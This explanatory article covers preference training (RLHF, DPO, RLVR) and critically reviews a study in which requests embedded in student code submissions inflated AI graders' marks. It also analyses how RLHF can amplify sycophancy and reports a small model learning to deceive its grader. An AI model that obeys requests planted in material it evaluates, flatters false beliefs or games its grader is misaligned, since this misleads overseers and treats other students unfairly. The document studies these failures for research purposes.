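# Does Training on Human Feedback Teach AI Graders to Comply Rather Than Weigh Evidence?

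## How language models are trained on preferences and used as graders

A grader, usually called an "LLM (large language model) judge" in technical papers, is a language model that assigns a mark, score or verdict to a piece of work. Teachers try graders out on exam scripts, researchers use them to score other models on benchmarks, and AI developers use them to produce the reward from which new models learn. Graders are usually general-purpose assistants prompted to grade, and developers train those assistants partly on what people prefer to read. Some researchers think this training makes them worse graders. *The Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of automated marking of student code, attributes wrong marks to "an excess of obedience" rather than weak reasoning.

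### From predicting text to following instructions

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. A base model would therefore make a poor grader. Given an essay and a rubric (the written criteria for awarding marks), it might as easily produce another essay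 as a mark.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. Developers train the pretrained model to imitate example answers to instructions. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), while the more recent Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million, most of them synthetic. But SFT only shows the model answers to copy, so it gives no signal that one answer is better than another or that a plausible answer is bad.

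Preference training supplies that signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check such as a unit test determines the reward. The sections below explain all three.

The best source of actual figures is a model whose developers published everything, such as *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). They released the data for each stage and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, ran two shorter pretraining stages, and then applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the pretraining stages took about 47 days and the later stages took about nine.

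Other recipes order the stages differently. Lambert describes DeepSeek R1 as going through a large run of RLVR, then SFT on roughly 800,000 samples, then a final run that mixed automatic checks with rewards learned from preferences. This matters for any argument about what "RLHF" does to a grader, because preference training is usually only one of several kinds of training a present-day model has been through.

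### How comparisons become a reward

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. OpenAI then used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number.

The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

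$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 0.5, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%. If the reward is higher by 2, the probability is about 88%.

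The raters' choices are known and the rewards are not, so training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the two answers' rewards currently differ by 0.5. The penalty is about 0.47 if the rater chose the answer with the higher reward and about 0.97 if the rater chose the other one, in which case the adjustment narrows the difference.

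Compressing preferences into a single number loses a lot of information. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward describes the group rather than any individual rater. A reward gap of 0.5 between two answers could mean that 62% of raters firmly prefer the first, or that every rater is wavering and would choose it 62% of the time. The reward also doesn't record why raters preferred an answer, so one that won because it was correct can get the same number as one that won because it was pleasant to read.

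### Optimising against the reward

In the last step of RLHF the model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the model towards answers that score well. Lambert gives the standard objective, written here for a single prompt:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

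The policy $\pi$ is the model being trained, treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers. The first term is the average reward of its answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy.

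The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want. With enough optimisation, a model can find answers that score highly but aren't good, a problem known as over-optimisation.

When $\beta$ is small, a mild preference among raters can turn into near-uniform behaviour in the model. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start, with the reward gap of 0.5 from before, and ignore all other answers. If $\beta$ is 1, the better-scoring answer ends up with a 62% share, the same rate at which raters preferred it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, its share is over 99%. The same amplification applies to any trait the reward favours, good or bad. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which studies models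 that endorse a user's false beliefs, starts from the same solution, but its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means more optimisation.

DPO optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. With this expression in the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO can train the policy directly on the pairs, widening the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers relative to the reference policy.

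The preference pairs don't have to come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model. No human compared the answers; the researchers assumed that the stronger model's were better overall. By that point, training Olmo to imitate the stronger model's answers had made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the two models' answers improved it. A model trained this way isn't straightforwardly learning human raters' taste for agreeable answers.

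Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference-based reward with an automatic check. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if a program finds the answer, 77, in its response, and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty for these runs, since an automatic check is harder to exploit than a learned reward. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped it and saw no over-optimisation as a result.

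No program can check an essay or a piece of medical advice in this way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that for such tasks, developers still rely on a reward model or on another language model acting as judge.

### What a grader receives and returns

A grader typically receives a single text prompt containing a description of the task, a rubric, the work itself and often a reference solution. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, for example, the grader receives the exam problem, a reference solution and the answer to be marked, always in that order. It returns scores on ten dimensions, ranging from correctness of the result to terminology and formalities.

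Graders give their verdicts in different forms. In *BriefMe* (2025), which tests models on work with legal briefs, the grader gives a score from 1 to 5 and a written justification. Liu and colleagues used whole numbers from 0 to 9. Some graders compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie, as the raters did for InstructGPT. A reward model can look like a grader because both output a number, and some papers call either one a "judge". But a reward model learns its standard in training, while a grader has to apply a standard given in the prompt.

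That difference explains why graders are almost always models that have been through the later stages of training. Applying a written rubric is a form of instruction-following, and base models are not very good at it. So even if this training makes graders too compliant, going back to a base model would not be a simple fix.

Researchers often use language models to grade benchmarks because the models are cheap. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes them as low-cost stand-ins for human evaluators. HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, counts 48,562 different criteria across those rubrics. Few research groups could pay doctors to apply them to every new model's answers.

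The same grading method can provide a training signal with almost no change. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a grader marks each HealthBench criterion as met or unmet, and the points attached to the criteria are combined into a single reward. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was also trained partly with a grader. About a fifth of the prompts in its reinforcement-learning stage were general chat, and another language model scored each answer to them between 0 and 1. Grading errors do more harm in training than in a benchmark, where they make the results misleading, because a grader that overrates some kind of answer trains the new model to give that kind of answer. Liu and colleagues observed this in a small model, which learned to produce outputs that deceived its grader and then deceived other graders.

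Exam marks have consequences for students. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for marking open-text law exams, concludes that the evidence supports using AI graders for practice feedback and benchmarks, but only as assistants to a human examiner when the mark counts. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The resulting duties, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight, apply from 2 December 2027.

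### Helpfulness and truthful adjudication

Helpfulness means serving the person who asks. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took it to mean both following instructions and inferring what the user intended, and measured it mainly by which answers contractors preferred. The contractors hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what those users wanted.

Truthful adjudication means giving the verdict that the evidence supports. In marking, the evidence is the script, read against the stated standard. Nagl similarly describes grading as applying a stated standard and giving reasons, and adds that features irrelevant to the task should not affect the score. Matching a human marker is a limited test of truthful grading, because markers can differ widely. When 15 or 16 markers each graded the same 15 German law scripts, the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by 6.47 points on average,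 on a scale that runs to 18.

A grade that fits the evidence is usually also the one that helps the user. Suppose a teacher sets the question about the sum of primes below 20, with one mark for listing the primes correctly and one for adding up the list correctly. A student wrongly includes 1 in the list and gets 78. The automatic check from RLVR would give this answer no marks. A grader with the rubric should give one mark out of two and point out the mistaken entry. The script supports that result, and it is also what a teacher with many scripts to mark needs.

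Suppose the teacher remarks that this student is the best in the class and surely earned both marks. Two marks would please the teacher, but the script still supports only one. A request from the student for a second look also changes which verdict would please the person asking, but it doesn't change the script. If the teacher decides that 1 counts as a prime for this test, however, two marks becomes the right verdict, because the teacher sets the standard. A good grader has to accept instructions about the standard while giving no weight to bare assertions about what the script contains.

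Preference training rewards what a rater liked at the moment of comparison, which can differ from what is in anybody's interests. This limits the objection that helpfulness, properly understood, can't conflict with the truth because a wrong mark never really helps a teacher. The objection may well be right about the teacher's interests, but it doesn't show that preference training rewards accurate marks.

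Many marking tasks are less clear-cut than arithmetic. People can legitimately disagree about whether an argument is persuasive or an idea novel, and the evidence may then support a range of marks. Giving way to the person asking still harms the other candidates, even if the mark stays within that range. German examination law, as Nagl sets it out, requires each examiner to apply the same standards to every script.

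OpenAI faced a version of this conflict in 2022. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, helpfulness to the user took priority during training, but contractors prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The InstructGPT reward model therefore learned from comparisons that were supposed to favor the helpful answer when helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness.

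## The claim that helpful models obey instead of weighing evidence

*The Compliance Paradox*, posted in January 2026, applies the argument against preference training to graders. The researchers found that models that gave a student's faulty program a low mark often gave it a much higher one after a request for a good mark was added to it.

Laid out as premises, their explanation runs:

1. Preference training rewards a model for doing what people ask.
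2. A grader meets requests inside the work it marks, as well as instructions from whoever set the marking task.
3. The grader satisfies those requests even when the evidence supports a different mark.
4. The fault is therefore systematic and exploitable, and fixing it takes a different kind of training.

The argument has a gap between its first and third premises. Preference training rewards a model for satisfying its user, who in marking is the teacher, but the request inside the script comes from the student. A model that had learned only to please its user would have no reason to do what the student asks. The argument works only if training taught the model something broader, such as to satisfy any request in its prompt. *The Compliance Paradox* does not show how a preference for satisfying the user's intent becomes a preference for satisfying the student's request.

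### What "systematic" and "exploitable" have to mean

A grader can make many errors without being biased, since the errors may cancel out over many scripts. The fault is systematic only if marks move in the direction of the request, and by more than they would if the same amount of neutral text were added. The shift also has to recur across models and kinds of work. If preference training is the cause, the shift should be larger in a model after that training than in the same model before it. A fault could easily meet the other conditions but not this one, in which case it would be real but not caused by preference training.

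"Exploitable" also requires that a student who controls only the submission, and not the rubric or the grader's instructions, can pick a method in advance that raises the expected mark for wrong work by enough to matter, for example from a fail to a pass. The method must work against the marking system a school actually uses, including any unit tests. A method that raises a quarter of marks and lowers another quarter by as much gains the student nothing on average.

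### How the researchers measured compliance

The researchers took over 25,000 student submissions in C, C++, Java and Python from four existing collections. Running them all through nine models would have cost too much, so they sampled 650 for the high-capacity models and 2,500 for the lighter ones. They put the margins of error at about 3.8 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. These margins account only for random variation in which submissions were sampled.

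Each grader had a rubric worth 100 marks: 30 for correctness on standard inputs, 30 for edge cases, 15 each for the program's speed and memory use, and 10 for format. It marked each submission first as the student wrote it, then again after the researchers added text that encouraged a high mark without changing what the program does. They tried 17 strategies for adding such text.

Their main measure, the decoupling probability, is the share of submissions whose mark rises by more than 15 points:

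$$\hat{P}_{\text{decouple}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i') - f(x_i) > 15\big]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's mark for the clean submission, $f(x_i')$ is its mark for the altered one, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (One passage in the appendix also counts a rise of exactly 15.) The model's own mark for the clean submission is a sensible baseline because it separates the effect of the added text from the model's ordinary disagreements with human markers.

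The appendix gives an example with four submissions. Their marks go from 85 to 95, from 30 to 90, from 45 to 65, and from 20 to 20. Only the rises of 60 and 20 exceed the threshold, so the decoupling probability is 50%. The average rise is 22.5 points. The severity index triples any rise that takes a submission past the pass mark of 50 and caps each result at 100. The four results are 10, 100, 60 and 0, which average 42.5.

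Now suppose a grader initially gives a wrong program 88. Even full marks would be a rise of only 12, so this submission can never count as a failure, and neither can any other with a clean mark above 85. Lenient graders therefore have fewer submissions on which they can fail. A strict grader that goes from 40 to 100 registers a failure and a lenient one that goes from 88 to 100 doesn't, although both gave full marks to a wrong program. The results table doesn't include each model's average clean mark, so some of the ranking could reflect how harshly the models mark.

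The researchers had human experts check 500 clean marks and found a correlation of 0.92 between the experts' judgments and the model's marks. That is good evidence that the grader ranked programs sensibly, but it doesn't rule out leniency, because adding 20 points to every mark would leave the correlation unchanged.

The choice of submissions matters for the same reason, because incorrect programs start with lower marks and have further to rise. *The Compliance Paradox* describes its samples as stratified and representative, but neither the passage on sampling nor the appendix gives the share of incorrect programs. An earlier paper by the same group, *How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025), used the same four collections and deliberately selected incorrect solutions. (The group has since withdrawn that paper, describing the January one as more rigorous.) If the later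 samples also skew toward incorrect programs, the rates describe what happens to bad submissions. That is the right population for studying undeserved passes, but the rates wouldn't apply to a typical class.

### The results for one strategy and for all of them

The headline rates all come from the one strategy that was most effective overall. The researchers print beside each rate how far it is above the model's average across all strategies, so subtracting that difference gives the average.

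| Model | Listed size (billions of parameters) | Decoupling, most effective strategy | Decoupling, average over strategies | Severity, most effective strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 97.1% | 39.4% | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 294 | 95.8% | 36.4% | 51.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 92.2% | 43.5% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 89.0% | 24.1% | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 83.6% | 60.0% | 42.9 |
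| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 77.7% | 38.8% | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | not public | 71.6% | none | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 32.4% | 24.4% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | not public | 29.5% | 25.4% | 0.6 |

GPT-5 has no usable average. Its reported deviation is zero in every language, which suggests that the researchers ran only this strategy on it.

A student needs only one method that works, so a school deciding whether to trust a grader should look at the worst case. On that basis, most of these models were unfit to mark programs unaided. The averages are more useful for judging whether obedience explains the failures. An overly obedient model should give way to most requests, and these models mostly didn't. Assuming the averages weight all 17 strategies equally, the average for the other 16 is about 33% for DeepSeek, 20% for Qwen3 and 24% for GPT-OSS. So Qwen3 gave way far more often than GPT-OSS on one strategy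 and slightly less often on the rest. That looks more like a specific weakness than a general tendency to comply, although the requests in some of the other strategies may have been less clear.

Some of the lower rates may not reflect compliance. For GPT-5 Mini, 29.5% of marks rose by at least 15 points, which alone should add about 4.4 to the severity index, but the reported index is 0.6. Both figures can be correct only if the remaining marks fell by more than five points on average, or if the researchers calculated severity differently from the definition in their appendix. The figures for GPT-OSS have the same problem. If marks did move in both directions, these graders were unstable rather than obedient.

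The withdrawn paper contains a similar pattern. For 11 of its 17 strategies, Sahoo and colleagues reported average success rates of 21% to 31% but average score inflation of −6.3 to +1.1. A student using most of them would have gained almost nothing or lost marks.

Marks can also change without any request to the grader. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, gave graders programs that behaved identically but differed in superficial presentation. Every grader they tested was biased upwards by some differences and downwards by others, and having the grader write test cases first didn't remove the bias. *The Compliance Paradox* has no condition with neutral added text, so its results can't show how much of a 24% average comes from the request. But the largest effects, such as a decoupling rate above 95% with a severity near 50, are far beyond what marks shifting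 up and down would produce.

Severity also has limits as evidence. The researchers take an index above 48 to mean that a model frequently gives full marks to code that doesn't compile. But a grader that moved every script from 40 to 56 would also have an index of 48, because the 16-point rise crosses the pass mark and is therefore tripled in the index.

### Do more capable models do worse?

The researchers also claim to have found "inverse scaling", meaning that models that follow instructions better are worse at resisting these requests. They base this claim on the models' size and on descriptions of certain models as heavily tuned for helpfulness, and don't score the nine models on instruction following.

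Six of the models have listed sizes. From smallest to largest, their headline failure rates are 78%, 97%, 92%, 32%, 89% and 96%. The rank correlation between size and failure is about 0.09, where 1 would mean the larger model always did worse and 0 means no relationship. When failure rates are averaged over all strategies, the correlation is −0.6, so the larger models tended to do better. The three smaller models average about 41% and the three larger ones about 28%. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but neither set of figures supports inverse scaling.

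Comparisons within a model family are more favorable to the claim. GPT-5 did much worse than GPT-5 Mini, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. But the 19-point gap between the two Llama models shrinks to less than one point when their averages are compared, and there is no average for GPT-5.

The researchers suggest that GPT-5 Mini's rate is low because it can't follow complex requests and so falls back on the rubric. They didn't test this, though they could have checked whether it carried out equally complex requests from its user. The figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) count against this explanation. GPT-5 Mini scored 62.3% and GPT-5 scored 69.6% on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. Their scores were 98.5% and 99.0% on a benchmark that requires text meeting various constraints, and 65.8% and 64.0% on OpenAI's own hard instruction-following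 test. These scores don't rule out the explanation, because OpenAI ran both models at high reasoning effort and the tests don't involve marking. Still, differences this small are a poor explanation for failure rates of 30% and 72%.

Llama-3.1-8B is a further difficulty, because it is a small model and gave way more often than any other. The appendix attributes the failures of small open models to limited capacity. Limited capacity then explains both why one small model resists and why another gives way, so it can't predict which small models will resist. The appendix also suggests that GPT-5 Mini may resist because of "Safety-First" alignment. If so, some kinds of later-stage training protect graders, and the problem is what developers reward rather than training on feedback as such.

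### How well each premise holds up

The premise that preference training encourages compliance is widely accepted. Coletta et al. (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, cite it as background to a benchmark that measures how far twelve models comply with instructions. But compliance varies by task. In 900 sessions covering six models and five kinds of task, *The Compliance Gap* (2026) found that models followed procedural instructions 97% of the time when the task was to keep an audit trail, 4% of the time on a privacy task and never on a file-reading task. It attributes the difference to RLHF, which rewards visible detail and helpfulness but not the order in which a model carries out its steps.

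If that is right, the premise should say only that preference training rewards doing what raters can see and like. Granting a student's request for a higher mark doesn't obviously qualify. A rater who took the teacher's side would prefer the accurate mark and reward the model for ignoring the request.

A grader can encounter requests inside a student's script because it receives the script as text in its prompt. The researchers put the requests there themselves, so their experiment can't show how often students do so. Encountering a request doesn't give the grader a reason to act on it. Coletta et al. note that developers also train models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user's messages. Requests from a third party's document should carry even less weight. A grader might still act on one because it mistakes the student's text for its user's instruction, and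 that could happen without any learned tendency to please.

The results bear most directly on the claim that graders satisfy requests instead of weighing the evidence. Each of the worst-affected models gave the same program a much higher mark when the request was present. The researchers go further and call this "capitulation" rather than confusion, because a confused grader would produce scattered marks and these clustered near the top. That is a fair argument against random error, but it doesn't distinguish a grader that puts pleasing the requester ahead of the evidence from one that misidentifies whose instructions it is following, since both would give marks near the one requested.

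The experiment also does not show that the grader noticed the error and disregarded it. A low mark on the version without the request shows that the model could find fault with the program. But the prompt allowed only five numbers in reply, so there is no written reasoning to show whether the model found the fault again in the altered version.

Independent evidence suggests that following instructions can reduce accuracy even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had solved, extracted from each successful answer a requirement it already met, and added that requirement to the task. Performance dropped, even though the old answers would still have been correct. This supports the idea that following instructions can conflict with getting things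 right. But the added requirements didn't ask for wrong answers, so the drop looks more like the extra instruction interfering with the task than the model deferring to it. Some of the marking errors could have the same cause.

Obedience alone also doesn't easily explain the differences between programming languages. GPT-5's decoupling rate was 91.0% in C++, 73.2% in C, 62.1% in Python and 60.1% in Java. The researchers attribute this to C++'s wordier syntax. A trained preference for complying wouldn't by itself depend on the programming language, so how the model reads the submission must matter too.

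The attribution to RLHF is the weakest part of the claim. The researchers never compare a model with its own checkpoint from before preference training. Their nine models differ in size, data, developer and later training stages, and any of those differences might explain the spread in results. They describe GPT-OSS as having had less aggressive instruction tuning, but they infer this from its resistance. GPT-5's result doesn't clearly support the attribution either. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that it had improved instruction following and reduced sycophancy (deference to the user), and GPT-5 still gave way on 71.6% of submissions. Reducing deference to users may not do much to stop a model following requests in a document, but without the same figure for an earlier OpenAI model, it is hard to know whether the training made GPT-5 more or less resistant.

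The paper separately argues that the flaw is "structural" because the failure rates for DeepSeek and Qwen3 mostly stayed flat or rose when the researchers moved from the smaller sample to the larger one. But marking more scripts doesn't train a model. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same failure rate, so we would expect a similar rate whatever the cause.

### What a different kind of training would have to achieve

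*The Compliance Paradox* introduces the term "adjudicative robustness" for its proposed goal, in which models are "conditioned to prioritize evidence over instruction compliance". This definition is incomplete because a grader still has to follow instructions about the standard. A grader should reach the verdict that the evidence supports under the stated standard, whatever requests or pressure come with the work.

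A test of whether a grader weighs evidence also has to check both that it resists pressure and that it updates on real evidence. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) starts from the observation that models give in to a confident user but fail to revise their answers when real evidence arrives, and it treats resisting and updating as separate demands. The decoupling probability measures only resistance to upward pressure, so a grader that gave every script 50 would score perfectly on it and still be useless.

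The researchers offer neither a retrained model nor a filter, and they call building and testing a defence an open problem, so the claim that graders need different training is an untested proposal. The same group has also pointed to measures that don't involve retraining the grader. In December 2025 it wrote that robustness depended more on "prompt control and sandboxing design" than on whether a model was open or closed, and the January paper recommends flagging submissions where unit tests and the grader disagree.

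The researchers acknowledge other limits. Their graders only read the code, whereas many real marking systems run it first, and a compilation check might reject some of the altered submissions before a model graded them. The results cover four programming languages and may not extend to others. The study could also understate the danger, because the researchers didn't let students argue with a grader after the first mark or use automated search to find more effective requests.

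## How a preference for agreement passes from raters to a trained model

*The Compliance Paradox* attributes graders' obedience to preference training but doesn't explain how the training would produce it. Shapira and colleagues explain the steps for sycophancy, such as endorsing a user's false belief. In their account, raters choose answers that agree with the user over answers that correct the user, the reward model fitted to those choices gives agreement a higher reward, and optimisation then makes agreement more common. Each step happens only under certain conditions, so the theory also predicts when preference training should make a model less sycophantic.

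### How optimisation raises agreement

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if $y$ corrects it, and let $r(y)$ be the answer's reward. Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees before preference training. The optimisation strength $k$ is $1/\beta$, so a larger $k$ means a weaker KL penalty.

Since the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{k\,r(y)}$, up to rescaling, the change in agreement is:

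$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A(y),\, e^{k\,r(y)}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{k\,r(y)}\big]}$$

The covariance and the average are both taken over the original model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers get larger multipliers on average than corrections do.

Suppose the model initially agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1.0, and every correction earns 0.5. At strength 1 the multipliers are $e^{1}$, or about 2.72, for agreement and $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, for correction. The new rate of agreement is

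$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7 \times 1.65} \approx 41\%$$

At strength 4 the same calculation gives 76%. This large rise doesn't require raters who strongly prefer flattery, since a reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to only a 62% preference.

The model's initial rate of agreement matters too. Because $A(y)$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two average multipliers, and $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of the facts is effectively protected. That is right for weak optimisation, but confidence protects the model less when optimisation is strong. With the rewards above, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches only 1.6% at strength 1 but about 7% at strength 4.

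When $k$ is small, the result reduces to a condition on average rewards:

$$p_{\text{new}} - p \approx k\,p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}[r(y) \mid A(y)=1] - \mathbb{E}[r(y) \mid A(y)=0]$$

$\Delta$ is the reward tilt, the average reward for agreeing with a false claim minus the average reward for correcting it. Weak optimisation raises agreement if the tilt is positive and lowers it if the tilt is negative. In the example the tilt is 0.5, so the approximation predicts a rise of 10.5 points at strength 1, compared with an exact rise of 11.4.

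Under strong optimisation, average rewards can mislead because a few answers with very high rewards come to dominate the model's output. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, earns 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so the tilt is positive. A model that starts at 30% agreement rises to about 34% at strength 0.5, but falls to about 7% at strength 2 because it now mostly produces the excellent corrections. A few very appealing agreeing answers can likewise outweigh corrections that score better on average.

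### From raters' choices to a tilted reward

Optimisation can only amplify a bias toward agreement that the reward already has. To find the source of this bias, Shapira and colleagues examine "mixed pairs", in which one answer agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it. Comparing two answers that both agree with the user might show which is better written, but it doesn't directly show whether raters like agreement.

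Their measure of rater bias averages the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, $y_1$, over the correcting one, $y_0$:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the log-odds for any pair equal the difference between the two rewards. Averaging over all mixed pairs then gives $B = \Delta$, so the fitted reward is as biased as the raters.

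$B$ can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, because log-odds give near-certain losses a lot of weight, so the fitted reward slightly favors correction. The sign of $B$ therefore depends on how strongly raters reject the worst flattery as well as how often they accept the mild kind.

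Real preferences never fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is still positive if $B$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is about 0.22, roughly the log-odds of a 55% preference. Below the threshold, the tilt may not be positive. They construct a case with four possible answers and inconsistent rater choices in which $B$ is +0.32 and the fitted tilt is −0.07.

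The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any pattern, so the bias it describes doesn't come from scarce data. More comparisons from the same kind of raters would only estimate that bias more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, similarly argue that if stressful working conditions push many raters' choices in one direction, averaging over more of them won't remove the shift. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't yet have data for it.

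Raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim because they find it kinder or more supportive, even when they know the claim is false. Or they might believe the claim themselves, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that if shared misconceptions are a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

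### A penalty that cancels the rise

The theory suggests a fix, which is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 brings the reward for agreement down to the reward for correction, so the model stays at 30% however strong the optimisation is. When rewards vary within each group, the required penalty depends on the strength:

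$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers $e^{k\,r(y)}$ for agreeing and correcting answers. This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that agree no more often than the original model. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of the corrections, so the model still learns to write good ones.

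The penalty stops agreement from rising but doesn't reduce the original 30%. It also requires a way to identify prompts with false claims and to detect agreement with them. If those prompts can't be identified, the penalty would also apply when the model agrees with users who are right. If the detector is faulty, the model could learn to agree in ways it misses. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of resources, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single shared one, which guarantees only that agreement doesn't rise on average. They have not trained a model with it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty when using a reward model to select answers.

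### Most prompts tilt towards correction

To see how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The factual questions came from a test set released with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user doubts an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. The researchers then compared the average rewards of the two sets.

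The tilt was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. On most prompts, then, corrections earned more on average. A reward model with no preference between agreement and correction would show a positive tilt on about half the prompts, so these models favoured correction overall. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, likewise interprets the theory as showing that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the comparison data.

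Agreement can rise sharply on a minority of prompts without changing the average. Suppose 35% of prompts have a tilt of +0.5, the rest have −0.5, and the model starts out endorsing the user's mistake 30% of the time on both groups. At strength 4, agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to about 5% on the second. The average is still 30%, so a benchmark that reported only the average would miss the increase in the first group.

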